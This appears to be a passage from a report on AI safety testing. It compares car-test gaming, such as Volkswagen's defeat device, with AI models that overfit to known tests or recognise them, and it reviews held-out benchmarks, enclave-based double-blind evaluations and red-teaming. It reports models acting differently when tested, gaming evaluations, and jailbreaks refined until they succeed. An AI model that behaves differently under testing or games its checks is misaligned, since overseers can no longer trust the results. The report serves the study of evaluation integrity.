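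## Evidence from car testing, where known tests have long decided sales

Car makers have designed cars around published tests for decades, and buyers and governments rely on the results. Researchers have measured how the same cars perform outside those tests, which is much harder to do for the dangers that AI release tests cover. In the best-documented cases, what makers did ranged from following a tester's advice to committing fraud.

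### Crash tests on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit that car insurers fund, crashes new vehicles and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, because people were still dying in cars that did well in its older frontal test. In the new test, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only the outer 25% of its front, as it might hit a tree or pole. The barrier misses most of the structure that absorbs the force in other frontal crashes. IIHS always put the barrier on the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver.

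At first only about 10% of the vehicles tested earned a good rating. By June 2016, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating. IIHS then took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side, a test for which nobody had prepared.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | Structure compared with the driver side |
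|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly weaker |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly weaker |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much weaker, though it looked the same |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Visibly different, with up to 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much weaker, though it looked the same |
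| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Visibly different, with up to 13 inches more intrusion |

Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit. In their paper on these tests, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) name it as the main reason for the different ratings. The RAV4's door came open, which in a real crash could let the passenger fall out. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see the difference between the two sides in the RAV4 and the Rogue but not in the other two lopsided cars, the Forester and the CX-5. The makers of those two had probably used a stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side alone.

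Cars are never quite symmetrical, since the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. That, or ordinary variation between crashes, could explain the small differences between sides in the Tucson and the CR-V, but not the difference in the RAV4. IIHS also ran its older frontal test on the passenger side of the RAV4, and the car did about as well as on the driver's side. Makers sell such models in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there run the older test on the right side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and in that crash the RAV4 protected only the driver's side, the one side that had been tested before.

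It would be harsh to call this cheating, since David Zuby of IIHS said the institute had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) also found that drivers of cars with a good rating were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020 than drivers of cars with a poor one, after adjusting for the type and weight of the vehicle and for who was driving. Overfitting to a test and a real gain in safety can evidently happen together, as in the earlier example of the ten pathways.

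IIHS usually tests only the best-selling version of a vehicle, which for Ford's 2015 F-150 pickup was the crew cab, with four full doors. After questions about the extended cab, which has smaller rear doors, IIHS tested that version too. The crew cab earned a good rating and the extended cab a marginal one, with a steering column that moved back nearly 8 inches towards the driver's chest. Zuby, in IIHS (2015), said Ford had added parts to the crew cab's frame to earn the rating and an award, but hadn't added them to the extended cab. According to Autoblog (2015), Ford replied that it had dealt first with the version that made up 83% of the truck's retail sales, and that the others would follow in the 2016 model year. The extended cab did get the parts, and IIHS's *2018 Ford F-150* rates it good from 2016 on.

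Both accounts may be true. Because IIHS tests the best-selling version, a company will strengthen the same truck whether its priority is protecting most of its customers or doing well on the test. An AI developer that tests only the most popular version of a model creates the same ambiguity.

### What makers did once the other side counted

In October 2017 IIHS began rating passenger-side protection and required a good or acceptable result for its top award. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that in the first group, ten cars earned a good rating, one an acceptable and two a marginal. None had the weak structure of the RAV4. Becky Mueller, who had led the earlier study, said some automakers had clearly been paying attention since IIHS published it, and pointed to passenger airbags that looked designed for the test.

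Those were midsize cars of later model years, so comparing them with the small SUVs is a little unfair. Another round of tests on small SUVs gives a closer comparison, and five of the seven earned good ratings, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. But the Chevrolet Malibu, rated marginal in 2017, was still marginal four model years later, according to IIHS's *2021 Chevrolet Malibu* page. By 2023, virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested had a good rating on both sides.

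Once nearly every car passes a test, the results give buyers little information. In 2003 only about one model in five earned a good rating in IIHS's original side-impact test, but later almost all did. IIHS then designed a version with 82% more crash energy. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reports that 20 small SUVs with good ratings in the old test got a wide range of results in the new one. IIHS (2025) lists several such replacements, including a test introduced in 2022 that has a dummy in the back seat.

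IIHS always made these tests public, and when it made them broader or harder, it published the changes. This works because a car can hardly pass a crash test without protecting the dummy in that particular crash, whereas a filter can pass a jailbreak test by recognising a phrase.

### The gap between laboratory and road in Europe

Until 2017 the European Union measured the fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars with a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle, in which the car runs on rollers. In 2009 the EU set binding CO2 limits based on this test, with penalties. Makers met the 2015 target of 130 grams per kilometre two years early.

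The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, studied what the cars emitted on the road. In *From Laboratory to Road*, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) gathered records on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries from drivers' fuel logs, company fuel cards and magazine tests. Emissions on the road were about 8% above the official figure for cars from 2001 and 39% above it for cars from 2017. The table gives their yearly estimates from one large source, a German website where drivers log their fuel. The last column is calculated from the other two.

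| Year | Official CO2 (g/km) | Estimated road CO2 (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
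| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 51 grams and road emissions by 19, so nearly two thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road. Road emissions fell by 4 grams between 2001 and 2008, before the limits, and by 15 between 2008 and 2017. Once the test carried penalties, the gap widened faster, but road emissions also fell faster. Other things changed in those years too, so the limits may not be the only cause of the faster decline.

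Tietge and colleagues rule out changes in driving style and the growing use of biofuels as explanations for the widening gap. They cite one estimate that tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory procedure account for more than half of the gap, and another that the resistance settings account for more than a third. These settings make the rollers imitate the drag of air and tyres, and they are based on figures the carmaker supplies. Independent organisations that measured the same resistances got higher values. The two estimates come from different studies and may overlap, so they can't simply be added together. The gap also tended to jump when a carmaker launched a new generation of a model, as one would expect if engineers fitted each new design to the test.

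Some of the rest involves no tuning. Laboratories test cars with the air conditioning off. Systems that stop the engine when the car is standing still save fuel everywhere, but they save a disproportionate amount in the test.

A carmaker that reported realistic figures had to spend more than its competitors to meet the same limit. AI developers face a similar pressure when known safety tests decide release, because a developer that doesn't tune to the tests looks less safe than one that does.

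The gap stopped growing after 2015. Carmakers had met their target, and the next one was years away. They may also have run out of flexibilities to exploit in the test procedure, or feared the scrutiny that followed the Volkswagen scandal. Tietge and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these possible causes.

### A better test, and a gap that grew again

From 2017 the EU phased in a new test, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The ICCT expected it to halve the gap but warned of new loopholes, as CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported. Both predictions held up fairly well. According to ICCT (2024), the gap for 2018 cars was 7.7% under the new test and 32.7% under the old one. By 2022 the gap under the new test had reached 14.1%. It took four years to grow that much, compared with six or seven under the old test, based on the figures in the table. The new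 test was still a much better guide than the old one.

The EU also required makers to fit fuel meters in new cars so that officials could collect road figures directly. For cars registered in 2021, the European Commission found a gap of 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. These figures are well above the ICCT's figure for 2022. The two estimates don't form a single series, and the difference between them suggests that even a measured gap depends on whose driving the researchers sample.

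The gap between official and real emissions is largest for plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or on petrol. According to EVMagz, a 2026 ICCT study found that 2023 plug-in hybrids emitted about 400% more than their official figure, or roughly five times as much, against 20% more for petrol and diesel cars. The official figure includes an assumption about how much of the time people drive on the battery, but real emissions depend heavily on how often owners charge it. Refusal benchmarks that contain only requests openly stating a criminal purpose rest on a similar assumption about users.

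### Volkswagen

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests. Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* quotes the agency's description of a "switch" that used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs closely matched the official test procedure. For example, a car on rollers can run for many minutes at changing speeds without anybody turning the wheel.

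Volkswagen's software ran the full emissions controls during tests but made them less effective in ordinary driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The affected cars in the United States included models from 2009 to 2015, and the Congressional Research Service cites a reported total of 11 million vehicles worldwide.

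More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed this, because each would have triggered the switch. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the ICCT, measured emissions on the road and found too much nitrogen oxide from both older and newer Volkswagen designs. The measurements did not show the cause, and Volkswagen admitted the second set of engine settings only after the EPA and California's regulator demanded an explanation, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Within days of notifying Volkswagen of the violations, the EPA told all manufacturers that it would add checks for such software to its testing, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015).

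The legal name for such a mechanism is a defeat device. The EU definition, which is almost identical to the American one (ICCT, 2016), covers any element of a car's design that senses temperature, speed, engine speed or any other parameter in order to switch part of the emission control system on or off, adjust it or delay it. The element must also make the system less effective in conditions that can reasonably be expected in normal use. The definition doesn't mention tests, and a regulator doesn't have to show that the maker hid anything.

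The definition does require something that senses. Reinforcing one side of a frame involves no sensing, and neither does supplying flattering resistance figures for a car, so the definition would not cover the RAV4 or most of Europe's CO2 gap.

### Ferrara's defeat devices in AI

In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Ferrara (2026) proposes applying the concept of a defeat device to AI. His opening example is Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta model whose leaderboard version differed from the public one. He argues that the term draws on decades of experience comparing cars in the laboratory and on the road, and that, unlike a neutral word, it marks a difference between test and use as a possible violation.

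In his definition, a model M contains a defeat device if some measurable property π of its inputs meets three conditions:

1. The property separates test from use, so that it is more common in one than in the other: P_eval(π) ≠ P_deploy(π).
2. The model's outputs differ systematically depending on whether the property is present, and neither the model nor its operators have declared that it triggers a change.
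3. The change is favourable. On the test's stated criterion φ, the average score under test exceeds the average score in use by at least some positive amount Δ.

In Volkswagen's case, π could be a steering wheel that doesn't move, and φ the nitrogen oxide limit. A filter that refuses a request and openly displays the reason does not meet the second condition. Ferrara does not require intent, so the mechanism may be installed by an engineer or produced by training alone. He classifies 19 of his 30 documented cases as produced by training alone, but he runs no new experiments and treats such natural emergence as a working hypothesis.

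The conditions can wrongly count ordinary overfitting as test detection. The model from the first section learned to leave password files alone but still uses a colleague's unlocked account in three cases out of ten. Every scenario in its test contains a password file. Suppose that in real offices half of the temptations are password files and the rest are unlocked accounts. The model then passes the whole test and misbehaves in 15% of real cases. Let π be the presence of a password file. It separates test from use, the model's behaviour depends on it, nobody has declared this, and the gap is 15 points. All three conditions hold, yet the model hasn't detected a test, because it would also leave a password file alone in a real office.

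Ferrara means to exclude such cases, writing that a model which simply does worse on unfamiliar inputs has no defeat device because the change does not depend on any property of the input. But it nearly always depends on some property, even if only how closely the input resembles the training examples, so his formula still includes these cases. He also counts memorised benchmark questions as a defeat device with an "implicit" detector. A model trained on thousands of near-copies of a test falls somewhere between memorising the questions and simply doing worse on unfamiliar inputs.

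A stricter rule would hold the task fixed and change only the cue. At the same speed and load, a Volkswagen pollutes more when its software no longer detects a test. The password model treats a given file the same way wherever it finds it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is closer to the Volkswagen case, since it misbehaved on some honeypots when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested. Ferrara's own detection method, which nobody has validated yet, follows this principle by varying one kind of cue at a time, such as the prompt's format, the user's apparent identity or signs of monitoring.

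Even this rule would cover some ordinary overfitting, such as that of the models that refused harmful requests until Golchin and Wetter removed the warning words. But a phrase like "without getting caught" is a fair reason to refuse, and the models would refuse a real criminal who used it. The term seems worth reserving for cues that are irrelevant to the harm and useful only for recognising a test, such as the angle of the steering wheel in a car's emissions test.

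The label "defeat device" matters because Ferrara wants it to carry legal consequences, including strict liability for devices that somebody engineered. Adding a filter rule for jailbreaks written as plays is much closer to Toyota's one-sided frame than to a defeat device. If the law treated such a rule as a defeat device, developers would have less reason to publish the kind of overlap between training and tests that Anthropic disclosed. A ban on defeat devices would also not have helped the RAV4's passengers, who got better protection because IIHS widened its test.

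### Why road measurement is hard to copy

All of this evidence depends on the outcomes happening often enough to measure. Every car burns fuel on every trip, so a few thousand drivers' fuel logs give a stable average. Frontal crashes are rarer, but according to IIHS they killed more than 1,600 front-seat passengers in the United States in 2014, and researchers can count those deaths.

The harms that AI release gates are meant to prevent are harder to measure in ordinary use. Suppose that one conversation in 100 million gives somebody decisive help with a weapon. A reviewer who reads a million conversations has a 99% chance of finding none, and could then say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million, 300 times the true rate. The reviewer also has to recognise the help, which may be spread over several harmless-looking requests. Developers already do the equivalent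 of road measurement for common faults, sampling ordinary use to look for problems such as needless refusals or a programming tool that takes forbidden shortcuts.

Evidence on deaths is also slow to arrive, whereas developers replace AI models within months. IIHS introduced the small overlap test in 2012 and published its evidence on deaths in 2023. Even then, it had to measure the effect across all frontal crashes, because the federal databases don't separately record the crashes that the test imitates.

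Attacks on AI models also differ from car crashes because an attacker can deliberately exploit the one weakness that a model's safeguards don't cover, and can do so every time. The RAV4's weaker passenger side mattered only in crashes that happened to hit it while somebody was sitting there. A driver with nobody in the passenger seat had the full benefit of the stronger side.

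## Held-out tests in practice: designs, costs and failures

Publishing every test, as IIHS does, works less well for AI safety than for crash safety, so some AI developers and outside testers keep test items from the people who train the models. How well this works depends on who holds the items, how the items reach the model, and what the developer learns after each run.

### Separation inside the developer

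The simplest arrangement keeps the test inside the company but away from the training team. Google described this arrangement in its technical report on the first Gemini models, and its guide *Evaluate model and system for safety* (last updated in November 2024) recommends it to other developers. Development evaluations run throughout training to measure a model against its launch criteria and check whether fixes have worked. They use public benchmarks and hostile queries aimed at particular policies. Assurance evaluations are for "governance and review", and a group outside the model development team runs them, usually after a training run or another milestone. Google manages their datasets strictly and feeds only "high-level insights" back into training. The guide also warns against using test data to train the filters around a model.

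Even high-level feedback can leak information about a held-out test. If the assurance team reports that the model fails mostly on requests disguised as fiction, the trainers can produce 5,000 practice examples of that kind without having seen a single test prompt. The next assurance score will then rise whether or not the model has become safer elsewhere. Reporting only pass or fail would leak less, though a long series of such results still leaks something, and a team that knows only that its model failed can't do much to fix it. One option is to give detailed feedback and then retire the test items that prompted it.

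Google's recent documents describe the separation differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists development evaluations, automated attacks, reviews before release, and red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses. The red team is separate from the model development team, which receives only high-level findings. The list omits assurance evaluations, but Google DeepMind introduces it as incomplete, so the company may still run them. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) has the same wording on red-teaming.

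Readers of these cards therefore know that separate people attack the model, but they can't tell whether a held-out dataset still affects the release decision. The automated safety scores in the cards come from development evaluations, which Google uses to improve the model. On one of them, Gemini 3 Pro had a violation rate 10.4 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. The same improvement on an assurance test would be stronger evidence. Google DeepMind reports that the model met required launch thresholds for child safety, but it gives neither the thresholds nor the scores.

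### Private tests run by outsiders

A company that separates its teams is still testing its own models. Government institutes, non-profits and specialist firms also write private tests, but they usually have to run them on the developer's computers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that when testers use a developer's ordinary online interface, the developer receives every prompt in plain text. Developers often promise not to keep records. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, worry less about broken promises than about test prompts accidentally ending up in a later model's training data. They cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in about half of 31 models.

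The tester could instead ask for a copy of the model. Some outsiders get direct access to weights for work that needs it, such as measuring activations. But Trask and colleagues know of no case where an outside tester received a leading company's weights in order to protect a benchmark.

Testing time is also short. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, July 2026). Several testers often share one access point with a cap on its use. A test with 500 long tasks that each need 200 calls to the model would take about 28 hours at 60 calls a minute, and more than four and a half days if four testers shared that allowance equally.

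Secret questions don't help if testers have too little time to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Testers also often work with an unfinished model. UK AISI tested a version of Claude Opus 4.5 whose outputs were less likely than the released model's to mention that it was being tested.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. It could also make testers less willing to withhold prompts from a company that asks to see them.

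Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a model can do harm before release, during training or internal tests, and some evaluators want outside testing to start that early. This would give testers more time, but the developer would also get results while it could still train against them, so testers would need to hold back some test items until the end.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

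FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability rather than safety, became the subject of an argument in early 2025 because it was less private than people had thought. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had commissioned its very hard problems from mathematicians and kept them unpublished so that models could not have seen the answers. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. In January it emerged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known.

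Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged that the organization should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on them. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April. That was lower than the score OpenAI had announced, but it isn't evidence of leakage, because the released version was different and used less computation, and Epoch's set of problems had also changed.

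A developer that keeps a promise not to train on test items can still overfit to them. If it has the questions and answers, it can run every version of a model on them, keep the best one, and see which kinds of problem need more practice. Epoch said it would withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. This check was sensible but imprecise, because a model that solved 25% of 250 known problems could, by chance alone, score anywhere between about 12% and 38% on 50 unseen ones.

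Epoch could have avoided most of the damage by stating from the start who had paid and who could see what. Readers of safety test results need the same information, particularly when the developer being tested has funded the test.

### Hidden prompts beside practice prompts

MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, splits its safety test, AILuminate, into a practice set for developers and a private official set meant to stop developers from training on the questions. The test sends a chatbot prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers in 12 categories, from violent crime to specialised advice. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's first full version.

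Three suppliers wrote most of the prompts, and MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool. Each has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set and use to look for overfitting.

Several AI models together judge the answers, and MLCommons keeps the details of this evaluator secret too. A developer that had it could install it as a filter, block every answer it would mark down, and get a perfect score without its product being perfectly safe. The top grade, Excellent, allows violations in at most 0.1% of answers, or 12 in 12,000. The lower grades compare a system with a reference built from the two best-scoring small open models.

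Because the two sets come from one pool, a model that does clearly better on the practice prompts has probably been fitted to them. The sets are large enough that, if 2% of a model's answers break the rules, a gap of about 0.35 percentage points between them would be more than chance usually produces. Ghosh and colleagues do not make this comparison, because they leave results for individual systems out of their paper on the grounds that MLCommons updates them online.

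A small gap between practice and official scores would need careful interpretation. Suppliers were allowed to write several variants of one prompt, provided the variants were not essentially the same. A random draw may then put one variant in the practice set and another in the official set, so that training on the first also helps with the second. MLCommons also tuned its evaluator on answers to practice prompts, so the evaluator may judge those answers more accurately than answers to official prompts.

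*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports measurements of this kind from a competition for AI agents that work with industrial equipment, though they concern ability rather than safety. Some entrants reached nearly perfect public scores with rules against particular errors, such as inventing equipment identifiers. The same rules caused new failures on the hidden scenarios, where other errors were more common. Among the top-scoring strategies, those that used worked examples overfitted least. In the part of the contest that tested carrying out tasks, public and hidden scores were almost unrelated. The public set was small and many entries scored near the maximum, which made such a mismatch more likely. A safety suite of a few hundred jailbreaks, nearly all of which a model resists, has the same two features.

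### What hiding the prompts leaves exposed

Developers can still read AILuminate's marking rules. In the specialised advice category, an answer to a medical or financial question passes if it includes a disclaimer anywhere in the text, whether or not the advice is accurate. Training a model to add warnings, as described earlier, would therefore work even on prompts it has never seen. MLCommons discourages any technique that raises scores without a matching gain in safety and can permanently ban offenders, but it relies partly on developers' own declarations to detect violations.

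The 12,000 hidden prompts are also no broader than the public ones. They are all single messages from two kinds of user, one who asks bluntly and one with a basic idea of how to mislead a chatbot. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get a much higher rate of unsafe answers. In an exploratory study by PRISM Eval, a testing company, a program revised jailbreak prompts according to how the target model responded, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Because the hidden prompts are fixed, they can't measure this weakness any better than the public ones can.

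MLCommons published a list of ways its benchmark could fail and marked which remedies it had adopted. It had not limited developers to a very small number of attempts, and it had not planted canaries, distinctive strings that would later reveal that a model had trained on the text. The list also includes the risk of sending prompts to developers during testing. MLCommons tested some systems through their developers' online interfaces, so those companies received at least some of the official prompts that were meant to be hidden from them.

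Secrecy makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check. Golchin and Wetter found the duplicates and warning words in AdvBench because they could read it. They could repeat the exercise on AILuminate's 1,200 public prompts, and the results would be good evidence about the official set if MLCommons picked those prompts at random. But nobody outside can audit the evaluator, which Ghosh and colleagues believe is the largest source of error. They designed it to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it marks many safe ones as unsafe. Developers who dispute a grade and customers who rely on one have to trust MLCommons.

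### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way to test a private model on private prompts without either side seeing the other's material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists the partners as Singapore's AI Safety Institute, MLCommons, the software non-profit OpenMined, and AVERI, an institute that works on independent checks of AI.

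The method uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also uses secret numbers set at the factory to sign a hash, a short fingerprint of the software it is running. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. If one character of the software changes, the fingerprint no longer matches.

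Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner gathers its weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and scoring code. They agree to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts an enclave. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and checks it against the software they agreed on.
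4. If their programs need to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its material for the other to practise with.
5. Each side uploads its real material. Either may black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A program called syft-restrict certifies that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
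7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

Step 6 addresses the risk that a hidden program copies the prompts and sends them to its owner, which encryption alone does not prevent. Any AI model, however secret its design, consists of long sequences of ordinary operations such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers. An evaluator who knows that the hidden parts contain only such operations does not need to know their order.

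The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on an NVIDIA chip in Google's cloud. AVERI used prompts from the AILuminate reserve that no model had ever processed, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and its staff judged the answers. Singapore's institute ran its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK institute, had used only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset.

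Trask and colleagues tested whether the method works and did not report safety scores. Citing an earlier measurement, they say the method adds less than 5% to the computation. They conclude that the main obstacle is the human effort of legal agreements and code review, which would be hard to fit into the few days that some testers get before a release. The largest models also need many chips working together, which the pilot did not attempt.

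### What encryption cannot prove

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the pilot. They could not run Gemini using only open-source components, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect and that was not on any approved list. Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source and get an identical copy, because each build includes a private signing key. Google's own service also signed and verified the enclave's report.

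The last gap matters more here than in most uses of an enclave. The standard guarantee is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to conspire to read the data. In this pilot, the cloud company also owned the model, so it was the party AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. With an enclave in another company's cloud and an independent service checking the report, evaluators would need to trust Google much less. The pilot still protects prompts better than an ordinary interface with a promise not to record them.

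Even a flawless enclave would show only that certain software ran on certain data and that neither side saw what the other supplied, not that the model inside is the one customers get. An enclave would not have stopped Meta from submitting a special version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena. An evaluator could fingerprint the weights, but someone would then have to check the weights on the company's public servers against that fingerprint. Safeguards outside the model raise the same issue. Google DeepMind lists product-level filters among Gemini 3 Pro's protections, and a test of the model without those filters measures a different product.

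The pilot avoided some of these difficulties because no release depended on it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* is dated July 2025, more than a year before the announcement.

The enclave also cannot show that the prompts were good or that the model did not recognise them as a test. A developer that had trained on AILuminate's practice prompts would still have an advantage in the enclave, since the reserve prompts are of much the same kind. The enclave does keep the prompts usable for longer, because evaluators can run them on one model after another without revealing them, and developers learn only from the scores.

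Hiding the answers from the developer also keeps it from fixing the problem or showing that the evaluator misjudged them, because a failing score alone doesn't show which answers failed. The evaluator could release a few failed examples and retire them, but this would use up its test items.

### Replacing the items

Testers who expect their items to leak can keep writing new ones, but a fall in the score may then come from a worse model or from harder questions. Google DeepMind updates the queries in its automated safety tests, and warns in the Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash cards that the figures are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Each card gives only the change from a previous model. A reader can't add up these changes to see how much Gemini has improved over several years, or whether small losses in each generation have become a large one. MLCommons requires developers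 that publish results from a retired version of AILuminate to label those results obsolete.

A tester can preserve the comparison by running one model on both the old and the new items. Google DeepMind did this in its cybersecurity tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version but completed none of the 13 in the second from start to finish. The old set could measure almost no further improvement. The new one may be harder, so only an older model's results on both sets could show whether Gemini 3 Pro had overfitted to the old one.

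New test items can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, he would have to buy information about them on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. If the tester runs it through a developer's ordinary interface, the developer may see all 20 flaws on the first day.

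OpenAI's replacement test for GPT-6 Astra used 20 recent but already public flaws in V8, which is much cheaper than using unpublished ones. Those flaws stay unseen only until developers train a model on newer text. Unpublished flaws would stay unseen longer, but anyone who stockpiles them could use them to break into other people's computers.

### Red-teaming that continues after release

Testing a safeguard against a fixed set of jailbreaks measures the share of known attacks it stops, while a red team that keeps inventing attacks can measure how long it takes to find one that works. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) bases a release decision on the red team's measurement. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without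 safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps towards that harm. Red team members, who are well paid for each success, try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how many they manage and how long they spend. The developer uses these records to estimate E(r), the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice is as likely to succeed after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards as after r/Q days without them.

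Suppose a project needs 150 requests and a novice makes five a day, which takes 30 days. If the red team's results imply another 60 days evading safeguards, the novice needs 90 days to get as far. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 30 days but only one in 20 for 90, the safeguards stop nine tenths of those who would otherwise have got that far. The developer combines such figures with experts' estimates of the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success, and releases the assistant only if the resulting risk is below the threshold.

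After release, the red team may spend months looking for weaknesses, search the internet for other people's methods, and buy jailbreaks on black markets. When the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation in which somebody suddenly releases a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any question. With their example figures, the risk takes about three months to cross the threshold, because attackers need time to use what they get.

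The developer in the example does not train on the red team's queries, so that its safeguards don't overfit to the team's strategies. It makes an exception for patching, and every 24 hours adds each discovered jailbreak to the training data of the model and its filters. This exception does less harm than it would with a fixed test, where a patch that recognises a single phrase raises the score as much as one that blocks the whole method. When a red team is still at work, somebody rewords the phrase an hour later, so the narrow patch hardly changes the estimated time to get past the safeguards.

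The measurement can still drift if the same ten people attack the same assistant for six months. The patches will increasingly target their habits, so the time they need to succeed will rise faster than a stranger's would. The developer could check for this by occasionally bringing in new attackers and comparing how long they take. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a public bounty programme could supply some of the red team.

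They also acknowledge that the approach suits only harms that take an attacker weeks of work and many requests, since a response that takes a month would come too late to stop an attack that takes an afternoon. The approach becomes harder when there are many routes to the harm, because the experts' requests may not represent them all. Estimates of how many attackers there are, and how persistent, are very uncertain, and a developer that always assumes the worst may raise so many false alarms that people ignore them.

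The plan also relies on the developer being able to restrict access. A company can do that with a model on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, it cannot restrict access when a red team finds a universal jailbreak a month later.

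## What company frameworks, official guidance and laws require

The hidden prompts, secure enclaves and paid attackers described above all need the developer's cooperation. Whether a developer has to cooperate depends on the company frameworks, official guidance and laws that govern its release decisions, and these mostly let the developer choose the tests and decide who sees them.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

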